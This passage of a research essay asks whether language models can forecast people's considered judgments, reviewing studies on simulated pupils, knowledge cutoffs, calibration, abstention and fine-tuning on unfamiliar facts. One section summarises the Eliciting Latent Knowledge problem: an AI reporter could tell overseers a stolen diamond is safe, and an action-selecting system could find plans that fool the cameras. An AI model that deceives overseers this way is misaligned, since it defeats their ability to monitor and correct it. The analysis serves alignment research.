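Newer models still have this problem. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, told six models to take a reading test as a typical Norwegian pupil aged 10 or 11, and warned them that the pupil might not always answer correctly. Real pupils got 69% of the questions right. The models got 96% to 99%, and the more capable models' scores were further from the pupils'. Random guessing got 38%, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's.

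Balog and Bakken then had the models read the text, write down at most four facts from it, and answer the questions from that list without seeing the text again. This brought the average score of the two best models to within 4 percentage points of the pupils', but it was much less successful at reproducing which questions pupils found hard. The correlation between simulated and real question difficulty was about 0.30 for those two models, compared with 0.90 between two groups of real pupils. Random guessing did better than the two models, at 0.41, presumably because guessing works better on questions with fewer options. A version that let the model pick two facts for each question reached 0.46 at best, but its scores were again far too high.

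The researchers also changed correct answers to wrong ones at random until the average matched the pupils', but the correlation was then close to zero. Clairvoyant Mean has the same weakness. It lowers its confidence by the same amount on every true statement, so it cannot be used to predict which ones people will get wrong.

A clearer description of what someone doesn't know may help. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied simulated pupils that help teachers practise. Each had a written profile of what the pupil had mastered and which misconceptions to keep. The researchers collected cases in which a simulated pupil had shown too much knowledge, and put the same questions to several models. The more capable models generally broke the profile less often, the opposite of the result on the reading test. Perhaps more capable models are better at following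 explicit limits but no better at guessing a "typical" pupil's limits.

Including the preceding conversation made the problem worse. GPT-5.3-chat broke the profile in 62% of the subtraction cases when it received only the teacher's last question, and in 70% to 90% when it also received some version of the conversation. The cases came from that model's own earlier failures, so its rates are probably higher than usual, but most of the other models showed a similar increase. More reasoning didn't reliably help. With the conversation included, GPT-5.5 broke the profile slightly more often at high reasoning effort than with no reasoning.

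#### Simulating a particular person

Detailed information about Alice may only slightly improve predictions of her answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, including tests of personality and reasoning, and had it answer new questions as that person. Across 19 studies with 164 outcomes, its accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.734 without any personal information and 0.629 for random answers. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance from the person's answer, as a share of the scale. The average correlation between people's answers and their simulations' answers was only 0.20.

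On questions with a correct answer, the simulations tended to answer correctly even where the real people made mistakes, although the model had the results of those people's reasoning tests. But most of the 164 outcomes concerned attitudes and choices, so the low correlation is only indirect evidence about how well a model would predict someone's conclusion after research.

A person's first answer may be more useful than a long profile. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. When six models had to make up the initial views, none matched the real ones, and the belief changes they then simulated were also unrealistic. When the researchers supplied each person's real initial view, five of the six models showed no systematic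 bias, although some made much larger errors on individuals than others. People often keep the view they started with, which explains part of this success. The result still supports collecting fast labels, because an initial view is a fast label from the judge in question.

#### Removing the knowledge

Another approach is machine unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to create beginners whom human students can teach. But a predictor that lost the Massachusetts totals after unlearning couldn't work out what Alice would find if she kept looking.

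*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) proposes keeping the knowledge and adding a second model as a supervisor. The supervisor would estimate the chance that a person with a given background knows a fact, and would accept answers that use the fact only that often. If it estimates that 30% of judges would find the spending totals, about 30% of the simulated judges could use them. This suits forecasting slow judgments well, because it replaces the question of what is true with the question of how likely the judge is to find out.

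### Prompted knowledge cutoffs

A judge can also be unaware of a fact because it came out after the judgment. To predict what Alice concluded in 2012, a recent model has to disregard everything that came out later, and the simplest method is to tell it to do so. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (October 2025) reports tests of such instructions on three kinds of question.

| What the model has to disregard | Example | Average success |
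|---|---|---|
| A later fact | Who is US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
| A later meaning of a word | What does "TikTok" mean, as of about 2010? | 70.0% |
| A later event that affected the answer | In what year are the Tokyo Olympics, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

The right answer to the last example is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the Games until 2021. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to notice that its answer depends on it.

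Those averages come from DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o. Models trained to reason did much better on the third kind of question. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70% to 72% of the time and OpenAI's o3 48% to 53%, depending on the wording of the instruction, compared with 13% to 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Working out what someone could not have known takes several steps, so some of this error came from a reasoning gap. But reasoning doesn't always help. It made no improvement when Li and colleagues told models to ignore later knowledge when forecasting.

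The test was also easy in some respects. For the first and third kinds, the model chose between two answers and succeeded if the instruction made it switch. Predicting a judge also requires estimating the probability the judge would give. A careful person in 2018 might have given a 97% chance that the Games would take place in 2020, and a model could switch its answer to 2020 without giving a probability close to that.

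### Telling the truth and simulating a person

A model that knows more than its judge can answer a question with either what it knows or what the judge would conclude. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why training may not determine which answer the model gives.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted footage looks good. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI would have to represent this in some form to predict the footage correctly, but the people watching would see only a diamond. The paper's goal is to add a component, the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

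The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases in which people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The direct translator puts what the AI has worked out into terms people understand, so its answer is what they should believe. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and gives that as its answer. Their answers match in training, but when a theft is too clever for people to detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

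Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and the direct translator doesn't. If Bob labelled the training examples, training would favour the human simulator, because a reporter that gave Romney's claim 70% would score better than one that gave the correct answer.

The human simulator is the right choice for predicting slow judgments. An editor who wants to know whether a fact-checker will pass a sentence needs a forecast that includes the fact-checker's likely mistakes. A voter who wants to know whether Romney cut spending needs the direct translator. A tutor needs the simulator to find out what a pupil believes and the translator to correct it.

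The choice matters most when a system acts on its forecasts, as in Christiano's earlier proposal to pick the actions that a person would rate highly after long consideration. If that person has only the camera footage, the system may rate a successful deception as highly as a safe diamond. With more cameras, the system might just find plans that fool those too. Christiano and colleagues would instead let people question the AI about what really happened, get the facts from the direct translator, and then judge whether they like the outcome.

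*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get a model from predicting people's judgments to reporting the truth. During training, the model learns how good the evaluator behind each label was. Developers then ask it for the judgment of an ideal evaluator. The fast, medium and slow answers in the 2018 dataset would be a natural source of such labels. But no label comes from an ideal evaluator, so the training data can't show whether the model has learned to report the truth or only what a somewhat more careful person would say.

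### Does a long enough judgment reach the truth?

Someone might reply that this distinction hardly matters for slow judgments, because anyone who thinks and searches for long enough will reach the truth. On this view, Bob is wrong because he stopped too soon. If so, Clairvoyant's error should fall towards zero as judges get more time.

The 2018 data can't settle this, because nobody had more than about eight minutes. That much time may be enough to make people confident without making them right, as the Politifact pilot suggested.

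If Alice takes a question seriously and has days instead of minutes to answer it, a predictor that knows the truth can plausibly forecast her answer with near certainty. This applies to questions that have a settled answer, reliable public evidence and wording that leaves little to interpret, such as whether a city has more than 50,000 people, or whether Moscow's population times the angle between the clock hands is under 15 million.

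The reply fails when the available evidence is misleading. Suppose an obituary printed the wrong birthday and every website copied it. Alice could check 20 sites and become surer of the wrong date with each one. A model with access to the birth certificate would have the right date, but it would mispredict her answer if it relied on that date. Similarly, looking longer at faked footage of the diamond wouldn't help.

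It also fails when careful people can disagree about what the question means. Evans and colleagues point out that the "truth" in the Politifact task is the slow judgment of an expert fact-checker, so Clairvoyant's error of 0.242 partly measures disagreement between the volunteers and PolitiFact. If Alice thinks any fair comparison of budgets must adjust for inflation, another week of research may only strengthen her disagreement with Jacobson.

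For some questions, the right answer depends on who is judging. Evans and colleagues began a third task, which asked researchers how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. Two researchers could each spend a month reading the same paper and rightly give it different ratings. To predict those ratings, a predictor would need to know about each person's research as well as the paper.

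Moral questions are harder to classify, because long deliberation can change the person doing it. Christiano and colleagues consider whether an alien form of life would matter morally, which people may not yet have the concepts to decide. They suggest relying on the judgment of one's future self, who can rely on a still later self, and so on. They admit that small errors at each step could lead this process to a bad conclusion. In one of their examples, a person watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant manipulator and decides five years later to devote their life to making paperclips. The person sees nothing wrong with how they reached that decision, but almost every version of them who saw a different advertisement would disagree.

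Their tentative remedy is to average over the versions of the future that look equally good to the person now, so that one odd outcome has little influence. A predictor asked for the person's actual conclusion can't average this way, because it has to know which advertisement the person will see.

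## Testing whether a given model can predict a judgment from the question alone

Before relying on a model to forecast Alice's verdicts, we can test it on questions she has already judged. Suppose she has spent days on each of 200 claims about state budgets and kept her notes. The model forecasts each verdict four times, with search switched off:

- from the question, answering directly;
- from the question, after thinking;
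- from the question and Alice's notes, answering directly;
- from the question and her notes, after thinking.

The first two runs are closed-book, and in the other two the notes are the only documents the model gets. None of the 200 verdicts may appear in the prompt or in any fine-tuning examples. The score for each run is the average squared error, as in the Oxford and Ought study, though a loss in bits would also work.

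We need two reference points to tell whether an error is high or low. The upper one is the error from forecasting Alice's average verdict every time. The lower one is the error that Alice's own inconsistency makes unavoidable, which we can estimate by having her judge some of the claims again a few months later. If her two verdicts on a claim typically differ by 20 percentage points, the average squared difference is 0.04. Her inconsistency affects both verdicts, so even an ideal forecaster of one of them would have an error of about half that, 0.02.

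Small differences between runs may be due to chance. If the change in squared error from one run to another has a standard deviation of 0.2 across claims, the average change over 200 claims has a standard error of 0.2/√200 ≈ 0.014. An average drop of 0.02 could easily be chance, while a drop of 0.06 almost certainly isn't.

### Reading the four runs

| Question, direct | Question, thinking | Notes, direct | Notes, thinking | Most likely explanation |
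|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low error | Low | Low | Low | The model has what it needs and can use it at once |
| High | Low | Low | Low | It has the facts but must think to recall them |
| High | Low | High | Low | It has the facts but must reason from them |
| High | High | Low | Low | It lacks the facts or can't recall them |
| High | High | High | Low | It lacks the facts and must also reason from them |
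| High | High | High | High | The notes leave something out, or the model can't use them |

Real results will be less clear-cut, and each can be explained in more than one way. For example, if notes and thinking help equally, the notes may have supplied some of Alice's reasoning as well as facts the model couldn't recall. We can check by deleting her calculations from the notes and leaving only the raw figures.

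When the notes help and thinking doesn't, the model may never have stored the facts, may have failed to recall them, or may have needed more time to think. Repeating the closed-book run with two and four times as much thinking tests the last possibility. If the error keeps falling, the gap is at least partly a reasoning gap. An error that stays level is weaker evidence against a reasoning gap, since even more thinking might have helped.

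If the error is high in all four runs, the model may lack facts about Alice, such as how strictly she reads the word "cut". If so, adding a dozen of her earlier verdicts to the prompt would help. If the error stays high, we can give the same prompt to a stronger model to see whether the reasoning was too hard for the first one.

Thinking can sometimes increase the error, because the model may work out the truth about a claim in the budget that Alice got wrong. We can detect this by scoring the forecasts against the correct answers as well as against her verdicts. Her notes can also mislead the model, for example if she copied out a figure that she later dismissed.

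An average over 200 claims may hide a mixture, such as 100 claims that need only thinking and 100 that need only evidence. Splitting the claims by something chosen in advance, such as their date, is safer than grouping them by which forecasts went wrong, because whether a forecast goes wrong depends partly on luck.

### Keeping the verdict out of the evidence

If the notes still contain the verdict, the results show the same pattern as an information gap. The model's error is high until it gets the notes and then falls almost to zero, whatever it was missing.

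The closest published equivalent of the four runs has this problem, because the summaries that DeVerna and colleagues supplied included PolitiFact's verdicts. With six summaries, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, and DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, both scored 0.89. Both scored far lower without summaries. The models could have reached 0.89 by copying the verdicts, so the scores don't establish that they lacked the facts and could use them without reasoning first.

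A headline, a closing sentence or a word such as "wrongly" can reveal the rating even after we delete it. It is safer to use the underlying sources, such as the spending tables for Romney's claim instead of Jacobson's article. We can also show the model Alice's notes without the claim and ask what she concluded. If it is much more accurate than always guessing her average verdict, the notes probably reveal her conclusion.

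Even a bare list of figures in Alice's notes may hint at her verdict, because people tend to write down what persuaded them. Evidence gathered by someone who doesn't know her verdict avoids this problem. If forecasts are worse with that evidence than with her notes, some of the benefit of the notes came from learning which facts she had found. Nobody will have that information when predicting a verdict she hasn't reached yet.

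### Separating stored verdicts from stored evidence

A low closed-book error may only mean that the model has memorised verdicts on these particular claims. Dates help to rule this out. A model can't have stored a verdict on a claim made after its knowledge cutoff, but it may have stored the facts if the claim is about earlier events. So there are three groups to compare:

- old claims, for which the model may have stored verdicts, evidence or both;
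- new claims about old events, for which it can have stored only evidence;
- new claims about new events, for which it has only general patterns and estimates.

Cutoffs are seldom sharp, so it is best to leave out claims from a few months on either side.

Another check is to alter the claims, for example by asking whether Alice would accept that spending rose by more than 20%, or by more than 30%. A model that has stored the totals can predict that she would accept the first and reject the second, while one that has stored only the rating of Romney's boast has little to go on. The right answer to numerical variations like these is clear enough that Alice needn't spend days on each one.

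We can also change the names. If the boast comes from an invented governor of an invented state, the model has no facts about them to recall. A model that gives this version nearly the same probability as the original was probably relying on a general assumption about politicians' boasts. Another test is to change the notes so that spending appears to fall. A model that still predicts Alice will reject the claim isn't using the notes.

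Finally, we can ask the model directly for each fact in the notes, several times and in several wordings, as Calderon and colleagues did with facts from Wikipedia. A model that gives the 2007 total only when prompted with the opening of an article about the budget has a recall failure.

A right answer to a direct question doesn't prove that the model uses the fact in its forecasts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes tests in which models take a shortcut even though they can answer closed-book questions about the relevant facts. A model could give both Massachusetts totals correctly and still forecast from the rule of thumb that politicians exaggerate. The altered claims would reveal this, because the rule of thumb gives similar forecasts for 20% and 30%.

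### Can the model sort the questions itself?

These tests need slow verdicts, which take a lot of work to produce. Testing would take much less work if a model could predict which questions it can answer.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the question supplied 20 training examples of knowing and 10 of not knowing. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, then gave well-calibrated estimates for new trivia questions. It assigned a higher P(IK) to a question it could answer than to one it couldn't about 86% of the time.

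It did worse on unfamiliar kinds of task. The same figure was 69% for writing short programs and 61% for completing stories (chance is 50%). Its estimates were mostly too low. Training on several kinds of task helped considerably.

The estimates did change when the prompt included evidence. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the researchers had trained the predictor only on questions without added context. Comparing estimates with and without notes could give a first indication of where notes would help, and it would not require any of Alice's verdicts.

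But P(IK) may mostly measure how hard a question is for models in general. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size and similar ability that had different pretraining data. There were 650 questions that only the first model answered correctly and 826 that only the second did. The first model's average P(IK) was 46% on its own 650 questions and 41% on the other's 826. The second model averaged 48% on its own questions and 41% on the first's. Both differences are in the right direction but small, and someone sorting questions for one particular model would be relying on them.

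P(IK) can also be high because a question is easy to guess. Owain Evans, first author of the 2018 study, gave the researchers the example of naming a composite number between 1 and 100, which a model could do about 75% of the time by picking at random. For true-or-false verdicts, random guessing is right half the time.

#### Confidence and abstention in newer models

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's decisions to abstain depended about ten times as strongly on its calibrated confidence as on the difficulty of the question. GPT-4o therefore had a usable confidence signal, but it applied its own threshold, abstaining half the time when its confidence was about 77%.

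Getting a model to apply someone else's threshold is harder. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the scoring rule in the prompt. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*. A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average by answering, so it should answer only if *p* is greater than *t*. The four leading models they tested abstained more as *t* rose. When *t* was 0.75 or 0.9, though, all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

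*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) examined the same rule with 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention but lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability that their answer was right. Frequent abstention is therefore weak evidence that a model is taking into account its chance of being right.

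Moon got better results by asking each model how likely its answer was to be right, using labelled questions to correct these probabilities, and applying the threshold outside the model. With labelled questions from the test, this clearly beat the added line at a threshold of 0.5. With labelled questions from a different trivia collection, it did worse than the added line at a threshold of 0.75. To use this method for Alice, we would need some of her verdicts on the same class of questions.

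In the PolitiFact study, the models could reply that they didn't have enough information. DeVerna and colleagues counted this reply as correct when their system had failed to find the summary that matched the claim. The models typically gave this reply for fewer than 10% of claims, and often for the wrong ones. The measure is a little harsh, since a model may know enough to judge a claim without the summary, but that wouldn't explain why models said they lacked information when they had the matching summary.

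All these studies concern a model's confidence in its own answer to a factual question. To predict Alice's verdict, the model should instead estimate the probability of that verdict, and its estimates should be calibrated against her past verdicts. Self-assessment is good enough to rank questions roughly and decide which to check first, but a new class of questions still needs the four runs.

### Training on verdicts that the model can't support

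If the closed-book error is high, fine-tuning the model on some of Alice's verdicts can teach it her standards. But some of those verdicts will depend on facts the model lacks, such as the budget of an obscure county. The model can memorise the verdict on a claim about that budget, which won't help with other claims, or it can learn what verdict unfamiliar claims usually get.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) call the second option an intelligent "blind guess" in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. This guess is the single set of probabilities that minimizes total loss when applied to every unfamiliar training example. With logarithmic loss, each label's probability equals its share of those examples. If Alice rejected 80% of the claims the model knows nothing about, the model learns to give every such claim an 80% chance of rejection.

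This is a sensible use of the base rate when the model gives a probability. But if it has to write a verdict, it will usually write "False" with no sign of doubt. If the training examples include Alice's explanations, it may also learn to support its verdicts with made-up figures.

Kang and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were all B or C, the model's predictions for unfamiliar test questions approached 50% B and 50% C. In another experiment, they labeled unfamiliar trivia questions in the training data "I don't know", and the model gave this reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. Assigning the same number of "I don't know" labels at random did not have this effect.

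Rewards had a similar effect. The model received 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. It guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, and increasingly abstained when that scored 0. In the second case, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if 2*p* > 3(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of being right, so *p* must be above 60%.

#### What happens to the facts a model already had

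Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that fine-tuning on unfamiliar examples can also damage a model's existing knowledge. They tested Google's PaLM 2-S on many factual questions, using ten prompts and repeated sampling. A fact counted as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts.

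The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Early in training, when it had learned few of the unknown facts, they did almost no harm. As it learned more of them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion. In the most extreme case, a model trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on facts the model had originally known very well was 95.6% when training stopped early and 55.8% when training continued until it had learned every example.

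Stopping training early, removing the unknown examples, or changing their answers to "I don't know" largely avoided the damage. With half the examples relabelled, the model answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right, and this accuracy didn't fall with longer training. Training on facts that the model recalled inconsistently gave better results than training only on the facts it knew best, apparently because it improved recall of other such facts.

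The study used a single model, but later work has reproduced the effect in others. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) saw accuracy on known facts fall by about 15 percentage points in their main experiment. They suspected that new facts were interfering with similar old ones. To test this, they taught a model the countries of made-up places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the codes.

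If the model had merely learned to guess, both kinds of name should have done similar harm. But guessing would show up mainly on facts the model had never known, and Kaplan and colleagues measured errors only on facts it had known before.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) looked at writing biographies of 500 people, many of them obscure, a task where such guessing is easier to see. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on three versions of the same answers, each with the same number of refusals.

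| Share of factual claims in training that the model already knew | Refusals | Claims supported by evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

This supports the idea that models learn to guess from examples they can't support, and it is also compatible with interference between similar facts. The caution also reduced the number of supported claims. The model trained only on known claims made 2,679, compared with 4,268 for the one trained on an even mixture. In related tests, a model trained in the same way also refused more questions it should have answered.

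Kaplan and colleagues limited the damage by penalising the model for drifting from the predictions it had made early in fine-tuning. This reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2 while still letting the model learn the new facts. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that the harm was worst when a whole category of facts was new to the model, even if the category was small. Adding some known facts near the end of training repaired much of the harm.

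If a model being trained to predict Alice's verdicts lacks the facts for an example, the trainer can leave the example out, add the evidence to it or replace the verdict with a base rate. The trainer shouldn't judge whether the model has the facts by checking whether it already agrees with Alice, because that would remove the claims she got wrong and teach the model to predict the truth instead of her verdicts.

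### Choosing what to do

The four runs suggest the simplest adequate method for a class of questions. If direct answers are accurate and the checks rule out memorised verdicts, the model can answer directly. If only thinking lowers the error, it should think first. If it needs notes, someone has to supply evidence or turn on search. If none of these is enough, the options are to report a calibrated probability or ask a person.

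That last choice depends on costs. Suppose a wrong forecast costs $1,000 and a slow judgment costs $200. If the model's more likely verdict has probability *p*, acting on it has an expected cost of $1,000 × (1 − *p*), which is less than $200 when *p* is above 80%. So if the probabilities are calibrated, forecasts between 20% and 80% should go to Alice.

#### A Fermi estimate

One question is whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between a clock's hands at 1:46, is less than 1.5 billion. Moscow has about 13 million people and the angle is 137 degrees, so the product is about 1.8 billion and a careful judge will answer "no". Most models probably know the population, so notes giving it should add little, but thinking should lower the error. It is sensible to let the model think, unless it turns out to do equally well without thinking.

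#### An old political claim

A model can predict Alice's verdict on Romney's claim after some reasoning if it can give the two spending totals and handles the altered percentages correctly. Otherwise, we should put the spending tables in the prompt.

#### Last week's claim

Suppose a governor said last week that the state spent less this year than last. The model needs to search, because its training text ended months ago and thinking can produce only an estimate from earlier budgets. In testing, the search should exclude other people's fact-checks of the claim, but it needn't in real use, because Alice may read them too. If nobody has published the figures yet, the model should report a probability close to the base rate and try again when they come out.

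#### A diagnosis that needs a test

A doctor will diagnose a bacterial throat infection only if a swab test is positive, and nobody has taken the swab. Suppose that 30% of patients with these symptoms have the infection, and that the test gives the right result for 90% of those with it and 90% of those without it. The chance of a positive result is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%.

The best forecast of the doctor's diagnosis is therefore 34%, although the chance of infection is 30%. The expected squared error is 0.34 × 0.66 ≈ 0.22, and neither thinking nor search can reduce it, because the result won't exist until the patient has the swab and sees the doctor. As Kalai and colleagues note, some questions are unanswerable whatever a model's size or its ability to search and reason.

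Four runs on past patients would make the gap obvious. The error would stay high until the notes included the swab results, and then almost disappear. The swab result practically determines the verdict here, so leaving it in the notes isn't a leak, but the doctor's written diagnosis still has to be removed.

#### A reader's opinion of a new paper

Suppose a model has to predict how useful a researcher will find a paper published this month. Given only the title, it lacks the paper's contents and most of what matters about the researcher. Supplying the full text leaves the information about the researcher missing. We could add the researcher's ratings of earlier papers and quick reaction to the abstract, but the *TASTE* results on research proposals suggest that the error may stay high even then. The predicted probability is useful for deciding which papers to show the researcher first, but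 if the opinion itself matters, someone has to ask the researcher.

### Repeating the test

The results apply only to the model, judge and class of questions tested. A newer model may have stored the Massachusetts totals, or may be able to compare them without writing out any steps. It may also lack facts that its predecessor had. Even models of similar ability can have stored different facts, like the two that Kadavath and colleagues compared. Further fine-tuning can also change a single model's results by making it lose facts, as happened in the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues.

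Facts also change after a model is trained, so questions that depend on a figure such as a city's population should move from prediction to search as soon as that figure may have changed.

We don't need to ask Alice for 200 new verdicts every time. We can reuse most of the old claims and add a few dozen recent ones to check for outdated facts and recalibrate the probabilities. The old verdicts have to stay private, because if someone publishes them, the next model may memorise them, and its low error then won't show how well it can predict Alice's next verdict.
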